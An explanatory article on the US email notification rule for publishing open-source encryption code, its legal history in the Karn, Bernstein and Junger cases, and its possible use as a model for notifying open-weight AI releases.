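# The US email notification rule for open-source encryption and its use as a model for open-weight AI releases

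## Export controls, published software and the special treatment of encryption

Encryption software scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States restricts its export because foreign governments and criminals can use it too. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued in January, allowed anyone to post encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program, on the internet without a license or a review, provided they emailed the government the code's internet address or a copy by the time they posted it. The rule followed years of litigation by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, the law professor Peter Junger and others, who argued that requiring a license to publish code violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. In 2021 the government limited the notification requirement to code that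 uses non-standard cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognized standards body has adopted.

Open-weight AI models have revived interest in this arrangement. What an AI model does depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and they cannot recall the copies once these are in circulation. The encryption email is an obvious precedent for anyone who wants the government to know about such releases without having the power to forbid them. The questions are whether a similar notice could apply to open-weight models, what it would achieve, and how much the encryption history proves about either.

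### What the regulations cover

The email rule is a small part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, commonly called "dual-use" items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR. It is a Commerce Department agency that was called the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) until 2002. According to BIS's *General Information*, the EAR also cover purely civilian goods and some military ones that do not warrant the State Department's stricter controls. In the EAR, "technology" means only the information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

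An exporter first has to determine whether an item is subject to the EAR. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines this to include nearly everything located in the United States, nearly everything of US origin wherever it is now, and some foreign products that contain US parts or depend on US technology. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license, and most exports don't need one. When an item does need a license, it is usually because of its entry on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a description and a reason for control (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). Encryption software is classified under 5D002, and in 2025 BIS wrote another entry, 4E091, for AI model weights. Even an unlisted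 item can need a license if it is going to an embargoed country or, for example, to a foreign weapons program.

If a programmer in Ohio has encryption source code, the code starts out subject to the EAR because it is in the United States. It falls under 5D002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items* requires a license for that entry to every destination except Canada. The programmer can look for a license exception, which is a standing permission to export without a license on stated conditions. If none fits, the programmer must apply for a license, and BIS reviews the application case by case with other agencies. In 1996 the Commerce Department told exporters of encryption to allow 40 days. This procedure is workable for a company selling to one foreign bank, but much less workable for a programmer who wants to give the code to everyone and so has no customer to name.

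### When posting a file is an export

The EAR's general definition of an export covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States. It also covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, known as a "deemed export". The deemed export rule does not cover object code, which is source code translated into instructions for a machine.

The definition of "export" is broader for encryption software. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export of encryption source code and object code software*, a person who makes 5D002 software available for transfer abroad from a website or file server has exported it, even if no foreigner downloads it, unless they took precautions "adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer".

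When Commerce first wrote this definition, in a rule published in the Federal Register (1996) on December 30 of that year, the required precautions in practice prevented programmers from posting code on an open website. The site had to verify that the address of every computer requesting the code was in the United States, warn each recipient about the export rules, and obtain an acknowledgment. Any other method needed BXA's written approval.

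### The general rule for published software

Putting almost any other software on a public website has the opposite effect and takes it out of the EAR. Unclassified technology or software counts as published, and so is not subject to the EAR, once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples in the current text, the eCFR's *Published*, include public libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that anybody may buy and websites that anybody may visit. Submitting a manuscript, an algorithm or a data set to a journal also counts if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. Material can count as published even if buyers must pay for it, but not if they are forbidden to pass it on.

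The exclusion protects the act of publishing as well as material that is already public. An official set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) included the case of a researcher who wanted to send a paper to a foreign journal, in a field where exports to every country except Canada needed a license. The researcher needed no license, because the EAR did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". Otherwise, authors could have freely published only what was already public, and the exclusion would have been nearly useless to them.

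The definition has two exceptions. The first covers encryption software under 5D002. The second, added in 2020, covers files posted online that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. Both exceptions reflect concern about what a machine can do with the file.

### A license exception is not an exclusion

Neither software that is not subject to the EAR nor software exported under a license exception requires a license, but the two cases differ in most other respects.

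Items exported under a license exception remain subject to the EAR. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions*, exporters who use an exception certify that they have met its conditions, must keep records, and in most cases cannot use it for destinations such as Cuba, Iran or North Korea. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any exception without notice on national security or foreign policy grounds, and can require an exporter to submit a notice before using one. None of these rules apply to software that is not subject to the EAR. BIS has no jurisdiction over that software and therefore no permission to withdraw, so it would have to change the scope of the regulations to regain control.

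The 2000 rule put published encryption source code under a license exception called TSU ("Technology and Software Unrestricted"), so the code remained subject to the EAR although nobody needed a license to post it. In September 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the provision to another part of the regulations. BIS now treats public source code as outside the EAR once the publisher has met the notification requirement, according to its guidance page *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*.

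The regulations are not entirely consistent about whether published encryption source code is subject to the EAR. Read literally, the definition of "published" keeps the source code subject to the EAR and releases only the corresponding object code. The section on encryption items and the special definition of an export release both. BIS's guidance follows the second reading, which also makes more sense, since it would be strange to release object code because its source code qualifies while keeping the source code itself subject to the EAR. Under either reading, publication alone does not release encryption code as it does other software, because encryption code must also meet the additional requirements in the section on encryption items.

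### The transfer from the munitions list

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled most encryption exports as arms exports. Encryption products were listed in Category XIII of the US Munitions List, under the Arms Export Control Act. President Clinton's Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), set the terms for moving them to the Commerce Control List. He issued the order on November 15 and directed the move in a memorandum the same day. Products designed or adapted for military use stayed on the Munitions List. The Commerce Department made the transfer in its rule of December 30.

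The transfer to Commerce did not loosen controls much, and the department itself described it as maintaining "a continuity of controls". Most encryption exports still needed a license unless they were going to Canada, and the Justice Department gained a vote in the committees that reviewed applications. The main relief lasted two years. During that time, companies could export products with 56-bit keys, the length used in the US government's own standard, if they committed to building or marketing "key recovery" products. These would let officials with legal authority obtain the unscrambled text without the user's knowledge.

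Keeping the controls in place after the transfer required special rules, because the EAR contained several provisions that could otherwise have freed encryption from them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had since 1969 told the government to consider whether foreign suppliers already sold a comparable product, since a control then fails in its purpose and only loses American firms business. Clinton made those provisions inapplicable to the transferred encryption products, saying that the facts about foreign products could not be presented to the public or a court without exposing classified information. For encryption, Commerce's rule also removed the allowance for foreign goods with only a small share of US content and the exemption for published software.

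The encryption rules had a temporary legal basis. The Export Administration Act of 1979, the statute behind the EAR, had expired on August 20, 1994, prompting a declaration of national emergency. *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls* (Clinton, 1996) describes the order as a further step under that emergency, which had to be renewed each year. The order drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign commerce during a declared emergency. Apart from a ten-month revival of the 1979 Act in 2000 and 2001, the EAR relied on emergency powers for nearly 24 years. The email rule of January 2000 was issued under them too. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed the old statute and gave the president broad authority over dual-use exports with no expiry date. If BIS wrote a notification rule for AI models today,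 it would do so under this permanent statute.

### Function against information

President Clinton gave the reason for treating encryption differently in Executive Order 13026. He wrote that the government had to control encryption software because of its "functional capacity" rather than "any possible informational value", so the order forbade officials to treat it as "technology".

That last step matters because the EAR treats technology as information. The usual argument for not controlling published information is that people learn from it and that a government gains little by restricting what is already in libraries. The order instead grouped encryption software with encryption hardware, treating it as a scrambling device made of code. A device works the same whether its maker sells it to one customer or offers it to everyone, so on this view publication is no reason to stop controlling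 it. The order does not mention published code, but Commerce drew that conclusion in its December rule, which kept encryption software subject to the EAR "even when publicly available".

The functional argument can explain why publishing encryption software did not automatically free it from control, but not why encryption was treated differently from other software. All software has a functional capacity, yet the EAR do not control published compilers or spreadsheets. Officials singled out encryption because they feared that people abroad could use it to keep secrets, which would harm American national security and law enforcement.

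Source code is also hard to classify as a device. Programmers read it, teach from it and use it to explain ideas to one another, but a compiler can turn the same text into a working program. When Bernstein, Junger and others challenged the controls, the outcome generally depended on whether the court regarded encryption as essentially expressive or functional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. BIS still treats encryption as functional, and its current section on encryption items repeats the 1996 rationale almost word for word.

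### The same code in a book and on a disk

Under the December 1996 rule, a printed book of encryption source code was not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a diskette or CD-ROM was. The book fell under a general exclusion for printed matter, which also covers newspapers, sheet music, maps and children's picture books.

Commerce stated this distinction but offered little defense of it. It partly fits the functional rationale, because somebody has to type or scan printed code before it can encrypt anything, whereas a file on a disk is a step or two from working. But the difference is only one of labor, and scanners were reducing that labor. Commerce evidently saw the problem, because in the same rule it reserved the option of controlling printed code that a machine could scan. The distinction between print and electronic media is still in the EAR, though it matters less now that a separate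 provision can release published electronic source code from the regulations. In 1997, an author could mail the book to a reader in Berlin, who was free to type in the code, but the author needed a license to post the same text on an open website.

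## The court cases over publishing encryption code

In the 1990s, Philip Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger each challenged the encryption controls under the First Amendment so that they could distribute source code in electronic form. They sued in different parts of the country, and the judges reached different conclusions.

How much each ruling matters today depends on which court issued it. A federal case starts before a single judge in a district court, whose decisions bind the parties but not other judges. The loser can appeal to a regional circuit court, where three judges normally decide the case. A circuit court's published opinion binds the federal courts in its region unless the circuit withdraws or overrules it, or the Supreme Court overrules it.

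### Karn's diskette

In 1994 Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes the printed source code of several encryption programs. The department replied that it did not control the book's export. Karn then asked about a diskette with the same source code, and the department said it was a munition. He sued, and in March 1996 Judge Charles Richey of the district court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government in *Karn v. Department of State*.

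The Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the Munitions List, so Richey did not consider whether the diskette belonged there. On the First Amendment, he assumed without deciding that the source code was speech. He concluded that the government was restricting the code only because of what people abroad could do with it, not because of the ideas in it.

That conclusion largely settled the case, because courts apply a more lenient test, called intermediate scrutiny, when a restriction on speech is a side effect of another aim. Richey used the version from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. Under that test, the restriction must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not burden speech more than that interest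 requires. Richey found that the diskette rule passed. He left it to Congress and the president to judge whether foreign encryption endangered national security.

This deference made Karn's most practical argument nearly useless. Anyone abroad could buy the book and type in the code, which suggests that controlling the diskette achieved little, but Richey would not second-guess officials who thought otherwise. In January 1997 the circuit court in Washington sent the case back without ruling on the First Amendment claim, because control of encryption exports had just moved to the Commerce Department.

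Bernstein had more success, mainly because his lawyers attacked the licensing procedure. A court can find that a procedure gives officials too much power over speech without deciding how dangerous encryption is.

### Snuffle

Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. As Judge Betty Fletcher explained in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Snuffle relied on a one-way hash function, which turns any input into an output of fixed length from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. The government controlled the export of encryption programs but not of hash functions. Fletcher wrote that Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, since a programmer could easily build an encryption program around any of the many hash functions already in circulation. He wrote Snuffle partly as a political argument, to show how this could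 be done.

Bernstein described his encryption method, Snuffle, in an academic paper and in source code that took up less than four printed pages. He later wrote instructions in English that were close to a line-by-line translation of the code. The source code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one and compiled the result. But the Department of Justice's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2002) quotes Bernstein's application to the State Department, in which he wrote that Snuffle had a practical use in encrypting live conversations.

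Bernstein made that application in June 1992, asking whether he needed a license to publish. According to Fletcher, the department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he could not send the paper, the code or the English instructions abroad without a license. Bernstein's list of documents in *Bernstein v. United States* shows that he spent more than a year writing letters to find out what the rules allowed, and made five more formal requests in July 1993. He sued in February 1995. That June, the department said its rules covered the code and the instructions but not the paper.

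### The district court rulings of 1996 and 1997

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the district court in San Francisco heard the case. In April 1996 she refused to dismiss it and held that source code was speech for First Amendment purposes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes this as the first such ruling. In the same opinion, as the Department of Justice later reminded her, she also called it "specious" to deny that source code was functional at all.

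In December 1996 Judge Patel struck down the State Department's licensing of encryption software as a prior restraint. A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops speech before it happens, and US courts presume that it is unconstitutional. A licensing system for speech can survive only if it has strict procedural safeguards, and Patel found that this one lacked them. According to a later summary of her decision by Bernstein's lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the rules set no time limit for a decision, provided no prompt review by a judge and did not require the government to go to court to defend a refusal (*Plaintiff's Second Supplemental Complaint*, 2002). Bernstein lost on several other points. For example, Patel held that the definition of "export" was neither vague nor too broad, although she found some exemptions for academic material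 impermissibly vague.

Within weeks of the judge's ruling, the Commerce Department's rule of December 30 replaced the licensing system she had ruled on. Clinton had ordered the transfer to Commerce in mid-November, before her decision, so the ruling did not prompt it. Bernstein added the Commerce Department to his suit and raised the same objections. He was teaching a cryptography course at the time, and his lawyers had to negotiate an agreement with the government so that he could give his web pages on the subject to his students. The agreement did not let him give them to the public.

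Patel ruled for him again in August 1997. She found the safeguards in the EAR, like those they had replaced, "woefully inadequate", and ordered the government not to enforce the rules against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. The order had little practical effect because the government appealed and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, put it on hold that September.

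### The Ninth Circuit on source code as expression

Three judges of the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in December 1997 and decided it two to one on May 6, 1999. Fletcher, writing for the majority, first considered whether Bernstein could challenge the licensing system as a whole, known as a facial challenge, when he had never applied to Commerce for a license. The Supreme Court had allowed a facial challenge in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), a dispute over a city's permits for newspaper racks on sidewalks. Under that decision, a person may bring one if the licensing system gives officials substantial power to favor some speech over other speech and is closely enough connected with expression to create a real risk of censorship.

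The EAR clearly met the condition about official power. BXA could refuse a license whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests, and the rules contained no more specific standard. Fletcher called this "little better than no constraint at all". She gave no weight to the government's promise that officials would not discriminate based on what an author had to say. Authors who know that an official can refuse them for almost any reason may censor themselves even if the official never abuses the power.

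The connection with expression was harder to establish, and Fletcher relied on how cryptographers use code. Bernstein had submitted statements from many experts, including Harold Abelson of MIT, who used the square root to show what a program can express. An equation can state what a square root is, but it does not explain how to find one. An ancient method finds it by making a guess, averaging the guess with the number divided by the guess, and repeating until the answer is good enough. Abelson wrote this method as a few lines of code, which state it exactly. Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations or economists use graphs, and nobody would doubt that requiring a license to publish equations restricted speech.

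The government did not seriously dispute this. It replied that source code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can control a machine without telling its user anything, and that the regulations targeted only this function. Fletcher answered first that source code cannot control a computer directly, since somebody must compile it into object code. This argument is fairly weak, because both sides had agreed that compiling takes the press of a button. Her better argument was that an added function does not cancel the protection that expression would otherwise have. If it did, she wrote, the government could censor ordinary speech as soon as computers could respond to spoken commands.

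The government also compared the EAR to a building code, which can affect a newspaper that wants a new printing plant but is not a law about newspapers. Fletcher rejected the comparison because a building permit gives officials only an occasional chance to punish a publisher, whereas the encryption rules regularly put scientists' writing before the licensing authority. She cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which companies said they had an incentive to keep quiet about the export process because they depended on the people who ran it.

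### The missing safeguards

After allowing the challenge, Fletcher tested the licensing procedure against *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court decision on film censorship that set out three safeguards for any system that requires official permission to speak. The censor may hold up the speech only for a short and specified time, a court must be able to review the censor's decision quickly, and the censor must be the one to go to court and prove that the speech can be suppressed.

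The EAR required officials to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the president. No deadline applied after a referral, so officials could avoid the limit by referring the case. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time". The applicant could not then go to court. The rules therefore lacked two safeguards, a firm time limit and judicial review. Judges disagree about whether every licensing system needs the third safeguard, and Fletcher did not need to settle the point.

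Her holding was narrow. She did not decide that all software is expressive, and she thought that much of it is not. She gave no opinion on object code, which leaves open how her reasoning would apply to other files that people do not write or read line by line, such as AI model weights. The Supreme Court has suggested that the government may stop a publication that would directly and immediately imperil national security, but the government did not argue that publishing Bernstein's code, Snuffle, would do this, so she did not rule on that question.

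Fletcher's reasoning concerned source code, but she upheld Patel's whole declaration in Bernstein's favor, which also covered encryption devices and technology. She accepted that Commerce would probably have wanted to keep its controls on hardware and object code even if it lost those on source code. But the regulations used shared definitions for all of them, and she refused to rewrite the text line by line.

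### The dissent and the doubtful vote

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to explain ideas, but he regarded it as mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. Programmers use languages such as C because writing instructions in ones and zeros would be far too slow. He argued that most people who obtain encryption code cannot read it, and that they want it to keep their messages private, not to discuss it. Nelson therefore considered exporting code closer to conduct than to speech. He also concluded that the rule was not directed at expression, because it covered both hardware and software but not printed articles.

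Nelson considered everyone who might download an encryption program, most of whom only want to run it, while Fletcher considered the cryptographers who write and study such programs. Bernstein had filed many expert statements that supported Fletcher's view, and the government had filed nothing to contradict them. But the experts were describing their own field, so their statements do not refute Nelson's point about everyone else.

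The two judges also disagreed less than the vote suggests. Nelson objected to striking down the system as a whole. He thought Bernstein might well have a valid claim that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, and would have sent the case back for Patel to decide that. Judge Myron Bright, who joined Fletcher to form the majority, wrote separately that he saw validity in Nelson's view of the code's function, and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

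### The withdrawal of the opinion

EFF's case summary, *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, reports that the Ninth Circuit ruled that source code was speech and that the controls on publishing it were unconstitutional. A panel of the court issued that ruling, and its opinion was in force for less than five months.

The government asked the Ninth Circuit on June 21, 1999, to rehear the case. In *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), the Department of Justice objected to the source code holding and to the panel's refusal to separate it from the controls on other encryption products. According to a mailing-list post signed Declan (1999), the government's brief also argued that judges were poorly placed to review these licenses, because each decision involved estimating how an export would affect American code-breaking. If that is right, the argument applies to any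 judicial review of the kind *Freedman* requires, not just to Fletcher's application of it.

On September 16, 1999, the administration announced that it would change the regulations substantially. On September 30, Chief Judge Procter Hug ordered a rehearing of *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* before a larger panel of 11 judges and withdrew the original panel's opinion. In January 2000 the new rule replaced the license requirement for published source code with an email to the government, and the court canceled the rehearing that month. It then asked both sides whether it should send the case back to Patel. Both said yes, and the court did so on April 11, 2000.

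The withdrawn opinion is therefore not a precedent, even in California. When Bernstein's lawyers cited it in 2002, the Department of Justice objected that they were relying on a decision "that no longer exists". Other judges may still find Fletcher's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

McCullagh (2003) reported in *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*, for the news site CNET, that Bernstein's lawyers came to believe the government kept changing the regulations to derail his case. The timing supports them, since the government announced its new policy in 1999 while its petition for rehearing was pending, but it does not prove that the lawsuit caused the change. The change certainly spared the government a decision by the full court, and Bernstein lost his 1999 victory as a result.

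### Junger in the Sixth Circuit

A week before the Ninth Circuit sent Bernstein's case back, another circuit court ruled on the same issue, and its opinion still stands. Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland and wanted to post encryption programs on his website for his students. When he asked the Commerce Department in 1997 how it classified his material, it replied that four of his five programs fell under 5D002 and so needed a license. It said that a printed chapter of his textbook didn't need a license, but that an electronic version would if it contained the programs.

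Junger sued and lost in the district court in 1998. Judge James Gwin held that encryption source code is "inherently functional" and called it indistinguishable from hardware built to do the same job. He reasoned that most people who export it are passing on a working capability rather than an idea, and that an activity does not fall under the prior restraint doctrine just because it is occasionally expressive. Nelson quoted this ruling at length in his dissent the following year.

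The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed Gwin on April 4, 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court called source code "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas" about programming (quoted by McCullagh), and held that the First Amendment therefore protects it.

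Gwin had used the code's function to decide that it barely counted as speech. Martin considered function at a later stage, when a court weighs the government's reasons for a restriction. He pointed to intermediate scrutiny as the test, as Richey had in Karn's case, but he expected more of the government. It had to show, rather than simply assert, that the danger to national security was real and that the regulation would reduce it. Martin accepted that national security can outweigh the freedom to exchange code, but he found that the evidence so far did not show whether it did in this case.

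Commerce had rewritten the rules less than three months before the Sixth Circuit decided Junger v. Daley, so the court told the district court to determine whether Junger could still challenge them and did not strike down any regulation. The decision's lasting contribution is its holding that source code is protected speech. The court did not apply intermediate scrutiny to any facts, and it did not decide whether licensing was a prior restraint, which was the basis of every decision Bernstein won on the regulations.

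Commentators disagree about which case is the leading one. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* names Patel's 1997 ruling, while a blog post, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), names *Junger*. The blog post's view is stronger because *Junger* is the only circuit court ruling among these encryption cases that remains in force. Courts elsewhere have also taken a similar approach. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software that unlocked DVDs, the Second Circuit in New York treated code as speech but held that its function affects how much protection it gets.

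### The challenge to the notification requirement

Bernstein was now a professor in Chicago, and the new rule let him publish most of his code without asking permission, but he thought it was still unconstitutional. In January 2000, McCullagh reports, his lawyers told the government in a letter that it could not require notice for code published on the internet when it required none for the same code printed on paper. After nearly two years of correspondence, they filed a new complaint in January 2002.

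The complaint conceded that the changes had "dramatically reduced" the number of situations in which Bernstein needed permission to speak, but it identified some that remained. For example, the exception covered code that a programmer could "compile", so EFF argued that programs in assembly language, which programmers "assemble" instead, might still need a license. Much of the complaint, though, was about the notice itself.

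Its main example was a conference at the University of Waterloo, in Canada, in October 2001. On the train there, Bernstein wrote an experimental program that generated random-looking numbers for use in encryption. He wanted comments on it from Robert Harley, an Irish mathematician who worked in France. The university did not let visitors connect their laptops to the internet, so Bernstein could not email the code to the government, and he did not show it to Harley because he feared prosecution. He argued that even with a connection, two people writing code together could not stop to send officials every new line.

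From this example and others the complaint developed three objections to the notice:

- It compelled Bernstein to speak to the government, and at a moment when doing so would discourage him from publishing or from sharing work privately. He had already spent more than 500 hours trying to work out which of his materials he had to report, and he expected to spend at least 50 hours a year on it.
- It served no real purpose, since it did not apply to printed code.
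- It was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment when it covered code in private letters to colleagues, because officials obtained the letters' contents without a warrant.

The prior restraint argument, which had succeeded earlier, was of little use against the notice requirement. The *Freedman* safeguards protect speakers from delay and refusal, and a notice involves neither if the speaker can send it at the moment of publication and no official can reject it. In 1999 Fletcher had said that controls on encryption might also raise problems of compelled speech, anonymous speech and the Fourth Amendment, but she left these "for another day".

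In its August 2002 reply, the Department of Justice defended the notice requirement as a regulation of what software does. It cited the Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* to argue that the prior restraint cases did not apply to a rule that did not depend on the content of speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, it argued, the requirement served a substantial purpose, because learning which encryption was leaving the country gave intelligence agencies "a valuable head-start" in dealing with it. The department also argued that the requirement imposed little burden, since everyone remained free to publish, and that the Fourth Amendment was irrelevant because nobody was seizing any software.

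The government also argued that the court had nothing to decide, because Commerce had given Bernstein three advisory opinions and his lawyers had ignored them in favor of his own literal reading of the rules. Officials had reviewed four of his programs and found that none needed an encryption license. He feared having to send as many as three thousand notices a year, but officials had told him they wanted one only when he used a new or different algorithm.

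At a hearing that October, the government's lawyer, Anthony Coppolino, went further and assured the court that officials did not want an email from researchers at conferences "every time they change something in an algorithm", according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003). He also said that commercial book publishers and people who published assembly-language programs did not need licenses.

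Patel dismissed the case in 2003 based on these assurances. She wrote that Bernstein could return "if and when there is a concrete threat of enforcement" against him for a specific activity. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse dates the dismissal to July 8 and writes that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he had not shown an injury that a court could remedy. Bernstein announced the dismissal on October 15 and writes on his website, cr.yp.to, that the case was not ripe, meaning the dispute was not yet concrete enough to decide. In both accounts, Patel did not rule on whether the new regulations were constitutional.

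The assurances that Bernstein quoted were narrower than McCullagh suggested when he described the notification requirement as one of the rules that the government "will no longer" enforce. They protected collaborating researchers from having to report each change, but did not excuse a programmer who posted a finished encryption program on the internet, and the requirement stayed in the regulations. A lawyer's promise to a judge is also easier to abandon than a regulation, which may be why Bernstein said he would be back if officials changed their minds.

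None of these courts decided whether the government may require people to report code that it cannot stop them from publishing. The notice requirement took effect after the licensing decisions, and the one judge who received full arguments about it dismissed the case without ruling on them.

| Case | What the court decided | Does it bind other courts today? |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn*, district court, 1996 | The government may require a license for source code on a diskette | No |
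| *Bernstein*, district court, 1996 and 1997 | Source code is speech, and both licensing systems were unconstitutional prior restraints | No |
| *Junger*, district court, 1998 | Encryption source code is mainly functional, and licensing it is constitutional | No; reversed in 2000 |
| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit, May 1999 | Licensing source code under the EAR was an unconstitutional prior restraint | No; withdrawn in September 1999 |
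| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit, 2000 | The First Amendment protects source code; no ruling on whether the regulations were valid | Yes, in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
| *Bernstein*, district court, 2003 | Case dismissed; no ruling on the notification requirement | No |

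## How the encryption notification worked from 2000

The email rule was a short paragraph in a long set of regulations written mainly for companies. The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) issued the regulations on January 14, 2000, to carry out a policy the White House had announced the previous September. Under the policy's first principle, officials would review encryption products before anyone sold them abroad. Free source code was poorly suited to this process because it often had no seller and its developers might change it every week. BXA wrote that it had taken the open-source approach to software development into account, and it let publishers of such code send a notice instead of going through a review.

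### Which code qualified

To qualify, encryption source code had to be public as the EAR ordinarily used the term, meaning that anyone could obtain it and pass it on. The code also could not be subject to an express agreement requiring a fee or royalty on commercial products that others developed with it. Copyright or a patent did not by itself count as such an agreement, so code under an ordinary open-source license could still qualify.

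Public code that carried a royalty fell under a different license exception, called ENC ("Encryption Commodities and Software"). Its publisher sent the same notice. If the publisher supplied the code directly to a foreign manufacturer that used it in a product for sale, the publisher also had to give BXA the manufacturer's name and address and a technical description of the product.

Source code could count as public without being on the internet. BXA's *Encryption Policy* (2000), a set of questions and answers issued that October, gave the example of source code distributed at an open session of an international standards body. It also said that a company's commercial product with open-source encryption built in could not use the exception for public code, even if all of its encryption came from a free library. The product had to go through the procedure for commercial products.

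### Writing to the government

The exporter (for code on the internet, whoever posted it) had to send BXA the code's internet address or a copy of the code. They also had to send a copy of the notice to the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator in Fort Meade, Maryland, the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications.

The notice was due "by the time of export". Posting the code counted as an export, so a programmer had to send the email before posting or at the same time.

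An open-source project called KSSL sent its notice on August 8, 2000. KSSL's *BXA Notification* (2000) cites the regulation and announces that files containing freely available cryptographic source code "are being published on the World Wide Web" at a given address. The Bureau of Industry and Security later suggested a standard format in *Notification Requirements for "Publicly Available" Encryption Source Code*, a guidance page based on the rules of December 2004. The format had the subject line "TSU NOTIFICATION" and fields for the names of the sender and the exporter, a contact, a telephone or fax number, the product's name and classification, and the address or a copy of the code. It had no field for what the code did, which encryption methods it used or who was likely to want it, so an official who wanted to know had to open the link and read the code.

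The sender normally heard nothing back. According to *Encryption Policy*, officials might spot-check the information in a notification but would not issue an official response. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) later told exporters that it would respond only if it had questions. This made the procedure fast, but publishers never received confirmation that their code qualified. A publisher who had misread the rule would have exported controlled software without a license.

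BXA estimated that a notice would take five minutes. That is plausible for writing the email, but it leaves out the work of deciding whether one is due. When the government announced the new policy, even Philip Karn, who had sued over the diskette, was still confused about when an email was enough and when the code needed a review (quoted in Laurie, 2000, *BXA press release URL; and where to get the regs in HTML*). Bernstein, an extreme case, complained of having spent more than 500 hours on the question, which is time that BXA's estimate did not cover.

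### What the notice allowed

After sending the notice, a publisher could export the code without a license to every country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The publisher could not "knowingly" export the code, or products developed with it, to those countries. This ban could have made the permission useless for code posted on an open website, because the EAR's definition of knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, and anyone who posts a file publicly can expect that someone in Iran may download it.

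BXA solved the problem by providing that posting source code where anyone could download it would not establish knowledge of a prohibited export. Posting also would not count as a "red flag", the EAR's term for a suspicious circumstance that an exporter must ask about before going ahead. These provisions protected only posting, so a programmer who emailed the same file to a colleague in Tehran still violated the rule.

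BXA also stopped requiring publishers of notified source code to screen downloads, a requirement that had kept encryption code off open websites since 1996. These publishers could now use ordinary public servers and allow anonymous downloads. Sellers of some commercial products still had to screen downloads, under a revised rule that required them to screen out foreign governments.

A separate section of the EAR restricted the technical assistance with encryption that Americans could give foreigners. BXA said this section did not prevent publishers of notified code from helping foreigners who were working with it. Without that assurance, an American on an international project could have posted a library but might have needed a license to help a Finnish contributor improve it.

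The duty to notify applied only to the initial export. People who later used the code did not have to send anything, and foreign products made with it needed no review. Mozilla, the open-source browser project, dates the release of its source code for SSL, the protocol that then encrypted web traffic, to February 11, 2000, four weeks after the rule took effect.

### Notice and the 30-day review

The January 2000 rule also relaxed controls on companies that sold strong encryption and kept their source code secret. They could now export to private customers in most of the world without a license, but BXA had to review the product first.

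The company filled out a form and sent a copy to the National Security Agency at Fort Meade. BXA required it to list every encryption algorithm and key length, and to explain how the product used them and what it did to data before and after encryption. The company also had to explain how it had prevented users from modifying the encryption. That question would have made little sense for open-source code, which is meant to be modified by its users.

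Thirty days after BXA received a complete request, the company could export to any customer that was not a foreign government, unless BXA had told it otherwise. BXA wrote that it used the review to classify products and "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction". In this respect, the review was more like a notice with a waiting period than a license. But before the product left the country, officials had time to ask the company questions and to suspend its eligibility if it didn't answer. With published source code, officials might learn of it only when it was already available to everyone.

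| January 2000 | Notice for published source code | Review for commercial products |
|---|---|---|
| What the exporter sent | An internet address or a copy of the code | A form and a detailed technical description |
| When export could begin | Immediately | After 30 days, unless BXA objected |
| Official response | None | A written classification |
| Foreign government customers | Allowed | License required, unless BXA classified the product as "retail" |
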